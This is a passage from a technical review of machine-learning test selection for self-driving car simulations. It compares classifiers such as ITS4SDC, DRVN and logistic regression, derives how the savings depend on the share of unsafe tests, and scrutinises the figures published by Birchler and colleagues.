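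The network never receives the car's speed, so it has to learn from examples that a long run of small angles followed by several large ones often ends in a failure. The backward pass is useful because BeamNG.AI plans ahead, so the car's speed at any point depends partly on the bends still to come. Güllü and colleagues found that the bidirectional version did better with 1,000 to 3,000 training roads, but the advantage had disappeared by 8,000. A single layer with 220 memory cells worked best, and larger networks did no better or learned less well.

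They compared ITS4SDC with SDC-Scissor's six classifiers on two datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. Dataset-1 is their own set of 10,000 roads, and Dataset-2 is 3,559 roads from Birchler and colleagues. Both sets came from Frenetic and used the same risk factor, speed limit and tolerance. On Dataset-1, ITS4SDC's accuracy was 87%, while the six classifiers averaged 61%. On Dataset-2, the figures were 63% and 61%.

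Güllü and colleagues count a pass as the positive result, so their precision and recall describe safe tests. High precision therefore means that few of the skipped tests would have failed, although they write that it avoids runs that don't trigger failures. The last two columns below convert their results into recall and false-alarm rate for unsafe tests. The conversions could be off by a few points because the published figures are rounded.

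| Method | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Recall, unsafe | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITS4SDC | Dataset-1 | Dataset-1 | 87% | 80% | 10% |
| ITS4SDC | Dataset-2 | Dataset-2 | 63% | 40% | 23% |
| ITS4SDC | Dataset-1 | Dataset-2 | 63% | 54% | 33% |
| ITS4SDC | Dataset-2 | Dataset-1 | 64% | 30% | 15% |
| Logistic regression | Dataset-1 | Dataset-1 | 63% | 27% | 15% |
| Logistic regression | Dataset-2 | Dataset-2 | 63% | 16% | 10% |
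| Predict a pass every time | – | Dataset-1 | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict a pass every time | – | Dataset-2 | 63% | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence that the order of the bends matters. Using only the shape of the road, ITS4SDC found about 80% of the failures and flagged only 10% of the safe roads. Logistic regression on the same roads found about 27% of the failures and was barely more accurate than predicting a pass every time.

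The results in the other rows are much weaker. Güllü and colleagues suggest that ITS4SDC did better on Dataset-1 because neural networks need a lot of training data, and Dataset-1 is almost three times as large. That could explain the second row but not the third, in which the model was trained on all of Dataset-1 and was still only 63% accurate on Dataset-2.

One possible explanation is overfitting, which Güllü and colleagues acknowledge. Frenetic makes new roads by altering and recombining old ones, so Dataset-1 may contain groups of similar roads. A random split would put roads from the same group in both the training and test data, and a network could score well by recognising them. Keeping each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data would test this. Overfitting isn't a complete explanation, though, because similar roads should also have helped SDC-Scissor's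 classifiers, which scored no better on Dataset-1 than on Dataset-2.

The problem could also lie in Dataset-2. Güllü and colleagues removed the false passes in which the car reversed to a nearby target, but they don't describe doing the same for this older data. The supposed ceiling of 60% also appears to come from Dataset-2, where neither a grid search over summary features nor a network that follows the order of the bends did much better than predicting a pass every time. A tester would want to rerun a sample of these roads and check the labels before blaming the features.

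### Road images and transformers

*DRVN at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) describes DRVN, a tool that avoids choosing road features by hand. It plots each road as a 224-by-224-pixel image and passes it to VGG16, an image-recognition network already trained on a large collection of photographs. Bartlett and colleagues added new layers to VGG16 and trained them, along with its last four original layers, on SensoDat roads labelled as passes or failures. DRVN keeps roads with a predicted score above 0.6, then chooses a varied subset by comparing how curvature changes along each road.

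A picture preserves the layout of the bends, but it is fairly coarse. A 200-metre map drawn on 224 pixels gives about 0.9 metres per pixel, so a 7-metre radius and a 9-metre radius differ by only about two pixels. Bartlett and colleagues also don't mention marking which end of the road is the start. Without a mark, a road looks the same in both directions, and the image doesn't show the network whether a hairpin comes before or after a straight.

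They also flipped and rotated the training images to make the network more robust. Rotation is harmless on flat ground, but flipping is less so. The car always drives in the right-hand lane, so mirroring a bend moves it from the outside of the curve to the inside, or vice versa. The paper's brief evaluation reports that DRVN outperformed random selection but gives no precision or recall.

RoadGeom uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Through self-attention, it compares all parts of the road directly and learns which are relevant to each other, whereas an LSTM has to carry information about an early straight through every segment up to a later bend. *RoadGeom Transformer-SDCTest at the SBFT 2025 Tool Competition* (Aryan, 2025) lists the tool's inputs as curvature profiles, relationships between segments and past failure patterns. The tool's final score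 balances the predicted probability of failure against the diversity of the chosen tests.

Aryan reports that RoadGeom took 5.09 seconds to start and 0.48 seconds to select tests, with a precision of 19%. Random selection in the ICST 2025 competition averaged 38%, though Aryan calls RoadGeom's performance strong. If its test pool was similar to the competition's, RoadGeom did worse than chance, although its emphasis on diversity may partly explain the low precision.

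### Road features compared with driving data

Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding measurements from the drive to road features improves predictions. They started with 200 features for each of 6,122 SensoDat tests. SDC-Scissor calculated 19 of these from the road, and the other 181 came from the car's simulated sensors. The researchers removed features weakly linked to the result, grouped similar ones, and kept the ten that together predicted the results best.

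Five of the ten features describe the road: its length, its total diversity area, and the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of its turn angles. The other five describe the drive. Three concern steering, one is the variation in electronic stability control activity, and one is the car's maximum altitude. Altitude matters even on a flat road because the car's sensor rises slightly when the car tilts in a hard corner.

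They then trained five kinds of classifier on 80% of the tests and evaluated them on the rest. Three were types already described. The other two were k-nearest neighbours, which predicts the most common result among the most similar training roads, and a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network.

| Classifier | F1, road features | F1, driving data | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.889 | 0.783 | 0.936 |
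| Multilayer perceptron | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.927 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.870 | 0.760 | 0.905 |
| Decision tree | 0.849 | 0.689 | 0.899 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.771 | 0.725 | 0.848 |

Combining the road features with the driving data worked best with every classifier. The paper presents this as a way to predict test outcomes without running the tests, but the driving data come from running them, so only the road features can be used for selection. With the road features alone, the random forest had 91% precision and 87% recall on this balanced dataset.

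These scores are far above 60%, and they come from five summary features that ignore the order of the bends. This is another reason to doubt that there is a general ceiling, even for the kind of features SDC-Scissor uses.

Most of the predictive power seems to come from road length. Its correlation with failure was −0.71, so tests on shorter roads failed more often. With equal numbers of passes and failures, this correlation means the average lengths of the two groups are about two standard deviations apart. If the lengths in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off on length alone would classify about 84% of the tests correctly. The decision tree with all five road features was right about 85% of the time, and the random forest about 89%.

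Birchler and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that a longer road gives the car more chances to fail. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues found that failing roads typically had a long straight followed by a sharp bend. On a map of limited size, a long road has to turn back and forth to fit, and frequent bends may keep the car too slow to slide off. The number of left turns also had a negative correlation with failure (−0.59), which supports this explanation. The diversity area was negatively correlated with failure too (−0.46), although Birchler and colleagues had expected it to increase with danger.

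No radius feature passed the first filter, which required a correlation of at least 0.3, although the minimum radius had ranked first on the AsFault roads. The competition rules may help explain this, because they reject roads that turn too sharply and so remove some of the tightest bends from the data.

The strong effect of length could also come partly from how the researchers put the data together. SensoDat's collections use different driving settings, and the study balanced passes and failures for each generator but not for each setting. If the collections with a more reckless driver had shorter roads, length would partly reflect driving style. The paper describes its 3,061 failures as all those available, but SensoDat has 12,654, so it is also unclear how they were chosen. Testing the classifier separately on each collection would show whether length still predicts failure when the driver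 stays the same.

### Newer predictors

More recent tools rank tests by predicted probability instead of dividing them into two groups. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) and *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) both describe competitions in test prioritisation. One SBFT entry was ITEP4SDC, a successor to ITS4SDC from the same group. It ranks roads by a failure probability based on their curvature, angle and length profiles, whereas ITS4SDC used only angles and lengths (Gullu, Shah and Pfahl, 2026, *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*).

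No published tool appears to use a language model to predict whether a car will fail on a given road. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) instead uses language models to generate scenarios for the MetaDrive simulator that resemble written reports of real crashes involving automated vehicles. The scenarios include four types of road, three kinds of movement by other vehicles, and hazards such as work zones. The system produces tests worth considering, but a tester would still need a predictor or a simulation to find out which of them the car fails.

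## How the saving depends on the share of unsafe tests

The same selector can save more than half of the simulation runs in one test pool and almost none in another. It saves time only by skipping safe tests, and a pool with a high share of unsafe tests has few safe ones. The size of this effect can be calculated from the definitions of recall and the false-alarm rate, but the results are predictions for a large pool, not measurements.

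### Runs per failure found

A fair measure of the saving is how many fewer runs the selector needs to find the same number of failures. In the invented pool of 100 tests from the first section, the selector ran 40 tests and found 16 of the 20 failures. A tester who picked tests at random would need about 80 runs to find 16 failures, so the selector saves about 50% of the runs. Comparing its 40 runs with the full 100 would give 60%, which is too high because running all 100 tests would also find the other four failures.

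In general, a pool of N tests contains πN unsafe tests and (1 − π)N safe ones. For each unsafe test found, a tester who picks at random also runs this many safe tests:

(1 − π)/π

The selector flags rπN of the unsafe tests and f(1 − π)N of the safe ones. A tester who runs only flagged tests therefore runs this many safe tests for each unsafe one:

(f/r) × (1 − π)/π

The selector multiplies the number of safe runs by f/r, so it avoids a fraction 1 − f/r of them at every unsafe share.

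The total number of runs also includes the unsafe test itself. It is 1/π without selection and 1 + (f/r)(1 − π)/π with it. The difference, as a fraction of 1/π, is the share of all runs that the selector avoids:

(1 − π) × (1 − f/r)

The first factor depends only on the pool, and the second depends only on the selector. With no false alarms, f is 0 and the saving is 1 − π, the most any selector can achieve. If the selector flags tests at random, f equals r and the saving is 0.

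### A worked example

Birchler and colleagues tested logistic regression on a pool in which about 5% of the tests were unsafe. Over 30 repetitions, it flagged 40 of 50 unsafe tests (r = 0.80) and 260 of 809 safe ones (f = 0.32). The ratio f/r is 0.4, so the selector avoids 60% of the safe runs. The table applies these two rates to pools with different unsafe shares.

| Unsafe share | Runs per failure, no selection | Runs per failure, with selector | Precision | All runs avoided | Avoided by a perfect selector |
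|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.0 | 8.6 | 12% | 57% | 95% |
| 30% | 3.33 | 1.93 | 52% | 42% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 71% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 1.43 | 1.17 | 85% | 18% | 30% |
| 96% | 1.04 | 1.02 | 98% | 2% | 4% |

When 5% of tests are unsafe, a tester without a selector runs 19 safe tests for every failure, and the selector reduces this to 7.6. When 70% are unsafe, the tester runs fewer than one safe test for every two failures even without a selector. At 96%, even a perfect selector would save only one run in 25, so the tester might as well run every test.

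Even with the selector, finding a failure can be slow when failures are very rare. If the selector worked equally well on a pool where 0.3% of tests are unsafe, still a higher share than among Spirale's roads, it would cut the runs per failure from about 333 to 134. At 12.4 seconds per run, the tester would wait about 28 minutes for each failure instead of 69.

### Precision and the saving

Precision moves in the opposite direction to the saving in the table. The selector avoids the most runs at 5%, where only 12% of the flagged tests fail, and the fewest at 96%, where 98% of them do. The reason is that precision depends on the pool as well as the selector:

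precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula and uses it to predict how precision changes with the mix of classes. Williams also examines precision gain, which corrects precision for the share of positive cases. Precision gain is (P − π)/((1 − π)P), where P is precision, and Williams shows that it equals 1 − f/r. It is therefore the fraction of safe runs that a selector avoids.

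Testers can therefore estimate the saving without knowing r or f separately. They need the precision of the flagged tests and the unsafe share of the pool, which they can estimate by running a random sample. In the invented pool, the precision was 40% and the unsafe share was 20%, so the selector avoided 0.2/(0.8 × 0.4), or 62.5%, of the safe runs.

Software engineers have had a similar argument about programs that predict which code contains defects. Critics called such predictors useless unless both precision and recall were high. Dekhtyar and co-authors (2007) replied that raising recall often lowers precision when defects are rare, and that low-precision detectors are useful in many fields.

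A classifier can distinguish unsafe road segments from safe ones well and still have low precision. Birchler and colleagues trained a random forest to predict which segments were unsafe for the moderate BeamNG.AI driver. It found 90.0% of the unsafe segments and flagged 15.2% of the safe ones, but only 4.1% of the segments it flagged were unsafe. They concluded that the segment classifiers had no practical benefit for testing.

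The low precision alone doesn't justify that conclusion. The published scores imply that only about 0.7% of the segments in the test data were unsafe, so a precision of 4.1% is almost six times what random selection would give. With f/r at 0.17, the classifier would avoid 83% of the safe segments.

The main difficulty is that a tester has to run whole roads rather than single segments. The dataset has about 13 segments per road. If each safe segment had an independent 15.2% chance of a false alarm, about 89% of the safe roads would contain at least one flagged segment. Running every road with a flagged segment would then avoid only about a tenth of the safe runs. False alarms probably cluster on certain roads, which would increase the saving, but the segment scores are still a poor guide to the saving on whole roads.

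### When safe and unsafe runs take different times

The formulas count runs, but testers usually care about time. Suppose an average safe run takes t_s seconds and an average unsafe run takes t_u seconds. The fraction of simulation time saved is then:

(1 − f/r) × (1 − π)t_s / ((1 − π)t_s + πt_u)

The second factor is the share of the pool's total simulation time spent on safe tests. It replaces 1 − π, the share of tests that are safe.

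Safe runs tend to last longer than unsafe ones if the simulation stops when the car leaves its lane. In one of the experiments by Birchler and colleagues, safe runs took about 50 seconds and unsafe runs about 38. At those lengths, with an unsafe share of 50%, the selector in the example would save 30% of the runs and 34% of the time. With an unsafe share of 5%, it would save 57% of the runs and 58% of the time. These two figures are almost the same because safe tests take up nearly all the time.

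The calculation assumes that the safe tests the selector flags are as long as those it skips. A selector that mostly flags long roads would save less time. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train and run the classifier.

### When the pool runs out

An existing pool of tests contains a fixed number of failures, whereas a generator can keep producing new roads. A selector with recall r can find at most a fraction r of the failures in the pool, even if the tester runs every flagged test. One of the pools that Birchler and colleagues built had 55 unsafe tests among 1,116. A selector with 80% recall would find about 44 of them and miss the other 11.

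Suppose a pool has 1,000 tests, of which 50 are unsafe, and r and f are still 0.80 and 0.32. The selector flags 344 tests, including 40 of the unsafe ones. Finding 40 unsafe tests by random selection would take about 800 runs, so the selector saves 57% of them.

The remaining ten failures are among the 656 skipped tests. To find five of them, the tester would have to run about half of the skipped tests, which brings the total to 672 runs for 45 failures. Random selection would need about 900, so the saving falls to 25%. To be sure of finding all 50, the tester has to run the whole pool, so the selector saves nothing.

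A low f/r is therefore not enough to make a selector useful on a finite pool. A selector that flagged only the ten most obvious failures and no safe tests would have an f/r of zero, but the tester would miss 40 of the 50 failures.

### Do recall and the false-alarm rate stay fixed?

The worked example assumes that r and f stay the same when the unsafe share changes. This is reasonable if the pools contain the same kinds of safe and unsafe roads in different proportions. Birchler and colleagues built their pools this way, by drawing different numbers of safe and unsafe tests from one set of runs. Between the pool with about 5% unsafe tests and the pool with about 70%, recall rose only from 80% to 85% and the false-alarm rate fell only from 32% to 31%, while precision rose from 13% to 88%.

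Outside an experiment, the unsafe share usually changes because the roads change. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warn against assuming fixed rates when the features cause the outcome or when a class contains subgroups whose frequencies can change in different proportions.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, reply that the assumption of fixed recall and false-alarm rates is often sound when the outcome causes the features. For instance, infection causes fever, so an epidemic increases the number of infected people without changing their symptoms, and a test based on those symptoms should keep the same rates. But they agree that fixed rates are unlikely when the features cause the outcome. This is the case in driving tests, where the shape of the road makes the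 car fail.

The rates can change with the mix of roads. Suppose a selector wrongly flags 10% of gentle safe roads and 60% of safe roads that the car only just manages. If the two kinds are equally common, f is 35%. If the generator makes nine gentle roads for every one that the car only just manages, f falls to 15%. A generator that searches for failures would probably produce more roads that the car only just manages, which would raise f.

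Medical researchers call this variation the spectrum effect. The usual advice, as in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, is to treat a test's recall and false-alarm rate as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, argue that the variation can be large enough to affect clinical decisions. They simulated a disease that doctors diagnose when a continuous measurement, such as blood glucose, passes a threshold. People close to the threshold are the easiest to misclassify. When the whole population became healthier, recall fell, but the false-alarm rate fell by a larger proportion, so f/r also fell.

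The lane rule is also a threshold on a continuous measurement, the fraction of the car outside the lane. The simulation suggests that if a new generator made every road slightly easier, a selector might avoid more of the safe runs than the formula predicts but miss more of the failures. Other changes to the roads could have the opposite effect, so a tester who changes the generator should measure r and f again on a random sample of the new roads.

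### Are careful drivers harder to predict?

Birchler and colleagues conclude that unsafe tests become harder to predict as the driving agent becomes more careful. Their evidence is that the classifiers scored higher as the risk factor rose and scored poorly for Driver.AI, which rarely fails. But a smaller share of tests is also unsafe for careful drivers, which lowers precision even if the classifier separates safe and unsafe roads equally well.

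The table uses the paper's results for logistic regression, with a separate classifier trained for each driver. The precision at a 50% unsafe share is r/(r + f), which removes the effect of the different shares. This adjustment only reweights the safe and unsafe roads already tested, so it doesn't require the rates to hold on new roads. The moderate driver has two rows because the paper may have swapped that driver's "safe" and "unsafe" labels.

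| Driving agent | Unsafe share | Recall | False-alarm rate | f/r | Precision in the results | Precision at a 50% share | All runs avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 87.3% | 41.4% | 0.47 | 43.3% | 68% | 39% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate (as published) | 45% | 65.3% | 22.2% | 0.34 | 78.1% | 75% | 36% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate (labels swapped) | 45% | 77.8% | 34.7% | 0.45 | 64.8% | 69% | 30% |
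| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 82.8% | 6.7% | 0.08 | 99.6% | 93% | 4% |
| Driver.AI | 19% | 56.5% | 43.7% | 0.77 | 22.7% | 56% | 18% |

Two further results suggest that the labels are swapped. An earlier version of the paper gives an accuracy of 70.9% for the moderate driver, which again implies an unsafe share of 55% instead of the recorded 45%. The pool experiments used the same driver, and their recall of 80% to 85% is also closer to the recall calculated with the labels swapped.

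With the labels swapped, the cautious driver is no harder to predict than the moderate one. When half the tests are unsafe, precision is 68% for one and 69% for the other, so the unsafe share explains almost all of the original gap between 43% and 65%. With the labels as published, the moderate driver is somewhat easier to predict. Either way, the cautious driver's result is fairly uncertain because its test data contained only about 63 unsafe and 174 safe roads. From sampling error alone, the 95% range for f/r is roughly 0.39 to 0.58.

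The F1 score has the same problem as precision. If the cautious driver's classifier kept its recall and false-alarm rate in a pool where 96% of tests were unsafe, its F1 score for unsafe tests would be about 92%, compared with the 90.4% that the reckless driver's classifier scored. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the class shares can reverse which of two classifiers has the higher F1 score. It recommends plotting such scores against the class share instead of reporting them for a single dataset.

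The reckless driver looks much easier to predict, with an f/r of 0.08, but the dataset had only 74 safe runs with this driver. About 15 of them were in the test data, and the classifier wrongly flagged one. With so few cases, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 32%, and f/r could be as high as 0.39. Brabec and colleagues warn that a small sample of one class can make precision estimates unreliable, and that resampling the test data to match a real-world share can make the errors worse. This uncertainty matters little for the saving, because even a perfect selector could avoid only 4% of this driver's runs.

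Driver.AI is the one clear case of a careful driver that is harder to predict. Its classifier had a precision of 22.7% when 19% of the tests were unsafe, only slightly better than random selection. The other three classifiers did worse, with f/r between 0.80 and 0.94. The mix of roads can't explain the difference from the moderate driver, because Birchler and colleagues tested both on the same roads.

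They attribute the poor result to the small number of unsafe tests, which they say biased the classifiers towards predicting that a road is safe. But they had rebalanced the training data, and logistic regression flagged about 46% of the roads as unsafe when only 19% were, so its problem was flagging the wrong roads, not too few.

A better explanation may be that Driver.AI bases its speed on each turn's radius, so it already slows down for the tight bends that helped predict the moderate driver's failures. Its remaining failures may depend on things that SDC-Scissor's features don't describe well, such as the order of the bends or an error in the assumed friction. Comparing the roads where only one of the two drivers failed would help test this.

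Careful driving alone doesn't seem to make failures hard to predict. The selector avoids 53% of the safe runs for the cautious BeamNG.AI driver but only 23% for Driver.AI, although both have low unsafe shares. The cautious driver also has the largest saving in the table, at 39% of all runs, even though more than half of its flagged tests are safe.

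## Measured savings in pools with few and many unsafe tests

Birchler and colleagues measured the saving in two experiments, each repeated 30 times. In the fixed-size experiment, the selector and a random baseline ran the same number of tests, and the researchers compared how many failures each found. In the ten-failures experiment, each ran tests until it had found ten failures, and the researchers compared how many tests each ran and how long they took.

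The tests used the older AsFault roads and the moderate BeamNG.AI driver. The classifier's training set had 2,034 unsafe and 2,034 safe tests, which left 509 unsafe and 1,061 safe tests for the pools. The 5% pool had 55 of these unsafe tests and all the safe ones, while the 70% pool had all the unsafe tests and 218 of the safe ones. Every test already had a recorded result and duration, so "running" one meant looking these up.

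The pools share many of their tests, and all 30 repetitions apparently used the same trained classifier. The repetitions therefore show how much the results depend on which tests come up, but not how much they would change with different training data.

### A fixed number of tests

The selector draws tests from the pool at random, one at a time. It adds a test to the list of tests to run only if the classifier predicts that the test is unsafe. The random baseline adds every test it draws. Both stop when the list is full. The published counts add up to 300 flagged tests over 30 repetitions, so each list held ten tests.

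The table gives the totals for logistic regression, which did best in all but one of the pools.

| Pool | Real outcome | Flagged and run | Not flagged, skipped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% unsafe | Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| | Safe | 260 | 549 | 809 |
| 70% unsafe | Unsafe | 263 | 48 | 311 |
| | Safe | 37 | 81 | 118 |

In the pool where 5% of the tests were unsafe, the selector found 40 failures in 300 runs, an average of 1.3 per list of ten. Birchler and colleagues report that this was 133% more than random selection found, so random selection found about 17. In the 70% pool, the selector found 263 failures, 30% more than random selection. In a balanced pool, it found 50% more.

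The selector's advantage shrinks mainly because ten tests picked at random from the 70% pool already include seven failures on average. In a pool with an unsafe share of π, the selector should find 1/(π + (f/r)(1 − π)) times as many failures as random selection. The table uses f/r = 0.40, calculated from the counts for the 5% pool.

| Unsafe share | Extra failures, reported | Extra failures, predicted | Extra failures, perfect selector |
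|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 133% | 133% | 1,900% |
| 50% | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 43% |

The exact match in the 5% pool is partly luck, because 40 and 17 are small counts. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 40% to 300% more failures. In the 70% pool, the range is about 19% to 42%, which includes the prediction.

Birchler and colleagues also estimate that skipping 549 safe tests in the 5% pool could save more than 200 minutes, at 24 seconds per test. That is the total for 30 repetitions, or about seven minutes each. The saving is only relative to running every test the selector drew. The random baseline also ran ten tests per list, so the selector's benefit in this experiment was finding more failures in the same number of runs.

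### Running until ten failures

The ten-failures experiment measures the saving more directly, because both methods end with the same number of failures. "Safe time" in the table is the simulation time spent on tests that the car passed.

| Unsafe share | Runs, random | Runs, selector | Runs saved | Safe time, random | Safe time, selector | Safe time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 171 | 98.5 | 72.5 (42%) | 8,079 s | 4,664 s | 3,415 s (42%) |
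| 30% | 35 | 19 | 16 (46%) | 1,243 s | 475 s | 768 s (62%) |
| 50% | 18.5 | 14 | 4.5 (24%) | 439 s | 214 s | 225 s (51%) |
| 70% | 14 | 11 | 3 (21%) | 193 s | 54 s | 139 s (72%) |

The selector saved 57 minutes in the pool with 5% unsafe tests and just over two minutes in the pool with 70%. But the 70% pool had the largest saving as a percentage of the time spent on safe tests. This explains two seemingly conflicting remarks by Birchler and colleagues. They write that the selector performs better when a pool has few unsafe tests, which is true of the minutes saved, and that it reduces the time spent on safe tests when a pool has many, which is true of the percentage saved.

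The ten failing runs took 375 to 391 seconds in total in every pool, whichever method chose them. Including this time, which a tester also has to wait through, the selector saved 40% of all simulation time in the 5% pool, 48% in the 30% pool, 27% in the 50% pool and 25% in the 70% pool.

The safe tests that the selector ran were slightly longer than average, at about 53 seconds each compared with about 50 seconds for those chosen at random. The selector therefore cut the time spent on safe tests by a slightly smaller fraction than it cut the number of safe tests run.

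### Which pools were these?

The first number in each pool label must be the unsafe share, although the published table describes the labels as the ratio of safe to unsafe tests. Random selection needed 171 runs to find ten failures in the pool labelled "0.05/0.95", but would have needed about 11 if 95% of those tests had been unsafe.

Elsewhere in the paper, Birchler and colleagues use the label "0.3/0.7" for a pool in which 70% of the tests are unsafe. It is therefore unclear whether 30% or 70% of the tests were unsafe in the one pool where a random forest beat logistic regression.

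The description of the experiment and the results also give different shares of unsafe tests. The description lists pools with 5%, 20%, 40% and 70%, while the results are for 5%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The run counts support the shares in the results. To find ten failures, random selection needed 35 runs in the pool reported as 30% unsafe, where about 33 would be expected, compared with 50 for a 20% pool. It needed 18.5 runs in the pool reported as 50% unsafe, where 20 would be expected, compared with 25 for a 40% pool. If the pools had been 20% and 40% unsafe, run counts this low would be very unlikely over 30 repetitions. The researchers had enough leftover tests to build 30% and 50% pools, so they probably did so without updating the description.

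### Is the saving a constant fraction?

With fixed rates, the selector should avoid the same fraction of safe runs, 1 − f/r, in every pool. The counts from the fixed-size experiment give 60% for the 5% pool and 63% for the 70% pool. Measured savings in safe time range from 42% to 72% and average 57%.

Much of this scatter comes from small counts. The next table compares the number of safe runs before the tenth failure with the number expected at an f/r of 0.40.

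| Unsafe share | Random, expected | Random, measured | Selector, expected | Selector, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 161 | 76 | 88.5 |
| 30% | 23.3 | 25 | 9.3 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 4 | 1.7 | 1 |

In the 50% pool, the selector did exactly as well as expected. Its saving was below 60% only because random selection, by chance, did slightly better than expected.

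The high figure for the 70% pool depends on a single safe run. Birchler and colleagues call their results averages, but all eight run counts are whole or half numbers. They look like medians, because the median of 30 whole numbers is always a whole or half number, while averages over 30 repetitions would usually have other fractions. With an f/r of 0.40, the selector would run at most one safe test in about 51% of repetitions, so the median would be one even though the average would be 1.7. A selector with a true saving of 60% could therefore easily produce the 72% saving.

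The results for the 5% pool match expectations less closely. Random selection needed 161 safe runs instead of the expected 190, while the selector needed 88.5, which was more than expected. Either difference alone could be due to chance, but together they are at the edge of the range that 30 repetitions would normally produce. If random selection had needed the expected 190 safe runs, the selector's saving would have been 53%.

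The results are broadly consistent with the selector avoiding a constant fraction of safe runs, about 60%, but the fraction may be lower when failures are rare, which is also when selection saves the most time. Someone planning tests for a pool with few unsafe tests could reasonably assume that the selector will avoid 40% to 60% of the safe runs, then measure the actual fraction.

### Choosing the longest roads

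A selector should also beat simple rules that need no training. Birchler and colleagues compared one such rule, running the longest roads first, with six classifiers on their newer set of 3,559 tests.

Eighty percent of the tests chosen by logistic regression and the random forest were unsafe, compared with 60% of the longest roads and 42.6% of randomly chosen tests. Gradient boosting did no better than choosing the longest roads, at 60%. The support vector machine and naive Bayes scored 40% and the decision tree 30%, all worse than random selection.

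Every figure except the random one is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that each method selected ten tests. In a related experiment on Frenetic's roads with the same driver, Birchler and colleagues state that each classifier selected the ten tests it predicted were most likely to fail. That experiment measured failures found per second of simulation. The last column of the table divides each classifier's score by the score of the random selection the researchers paired with it.

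| Method | Failures in the road-length comparison, if ten tests | Failures per second, relative to random |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 1.7 |
| Random forest | 8 | 1.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 6 | 2.1 |
| Support vector machine | 4 | 1.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 4 | 1.1 |
| Decision tree | 3 | 0.9 |
| Longest roads | 6 | – |
| Random | 4.3 | 1.0 |

Ten tests are too few to show that logistic regression beats the length rule. If two methods were equally good, a difference at least as large as eight failures against six would occur more than half the time. Reliably telling an 80% failure rate from a 60% one would take about 80 tests per method.

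The evidence that logistic regression beats random selection is stronger. If each test had a 42.6% chance of failing, eight or more failures in ten would occur only about 2% of the time. Trying six classifiers raises the chance that at least one gets such a result by luck, but logistic regression also did well in the larger fixed-size experiment.

The poor results are just as uncertain. Random selection would find three or fewer failures in ten tests about a third of the time, so the decision tree's score doesn't show that it is worse than chance. Random selection would also find six or more about a fifth of the time, so the length rule's score doesn't show that it is better than chance.

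The two columns also show different results for some classifiers. The support vector machine did slightly worse than random selection in one experiment and almost twice as well as it in the other. Even the random scores in the second experiment varied from 0.19% to 0.26% across the classifiers they were paired with. That variation must come from which tests were drawn, because random selection doesn't use the classifier.

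The units in the second experiment are also puzzling. A typical score of 0.22% for random selection means one failure every 455 seconds. About a third of the tests were unsafe, so an average test would have lasted about 155 seconds, over 12 times the average of 12.4 seconds that Birchler and colleagues recorded for the 3,559 tests. Therefore, only the relative scores are useful.

The length rule may not work on other roads. Among the SensoDat tests that Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues analysed, those with shorter roads failed more often, so picking the longest roads there would probably do worse than picking at random.

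### What "170%" means

In the 2021 preprint of the study, Birchler and colleagues write that the selector reduced the time spent on irrelevant tests by about 170%. Time can't be reduced by more than 100%, so the figure must instead compare the selector's time with that of random selection. Random selection may have taken 170% more time than the selector, or 170% as much. The same ambiguity applies to the other speed-ups they published.

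| Published figure | Time saved if random took this much more | Time saved if random took this much in total |
|---|---|---|
| 107% | 52% | 7% |
| 158% | 61% | 37% |
| 170% | 63% | 41% |

The preprint's figure more likely means "170% more." Birchler and colleagues give it for the pool with the most unsafe tests, just after writing that random selection spent 85% more time on safe tests in the 5% pool. An increase of 170% also matches the counts from the fixed-size experiment. In the 70% pool, f/r was 0.37, so random selection should spend about 2.7 times as long (1/0.37), or 170% longer, on safe tests for the same number of failures.

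The times in the ten-failures table don't match either percentage. Based on those times, random selection's safe time is 73% higher in the 5% pool and 257% higher in the 70% pool. The difference could arise if the table gives medians and the text uses averages.

Birchler and colleagues published the journal version in April 2023. It keeps the table but replaces the 170% claim with the figures of 80%, 60% and 42.6% from the road-length comparison, which was a different experiment on different roads. The abstract's accuracy of 70%, precision of 65% and recall of 80% come from a separate six-hour experiment in which the generator produced new tests while the selector ran.

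The wider range of speed-ups comes from a 2022 paper by Birchler, Ganz and colleagues. *Cost-effective Simulation-based Test Selection in Self-driving Cars Software with SDC-Scissor* reported speed-ups of about 170% for logistic regression on the AsFault roads, and 107% for logistic regression and 158% for naive Bayes on the Frenetic roads. The researchers trained the classifiers on 70% of the AsFault tests and let the selector and the random baseline choose the same number of tests from the rest. This design resembles the fixed-size experiment. The selector spends less time on safe tests partly because it spends more on unsafe ones, so the speed-up isn't a saving in total testing time.

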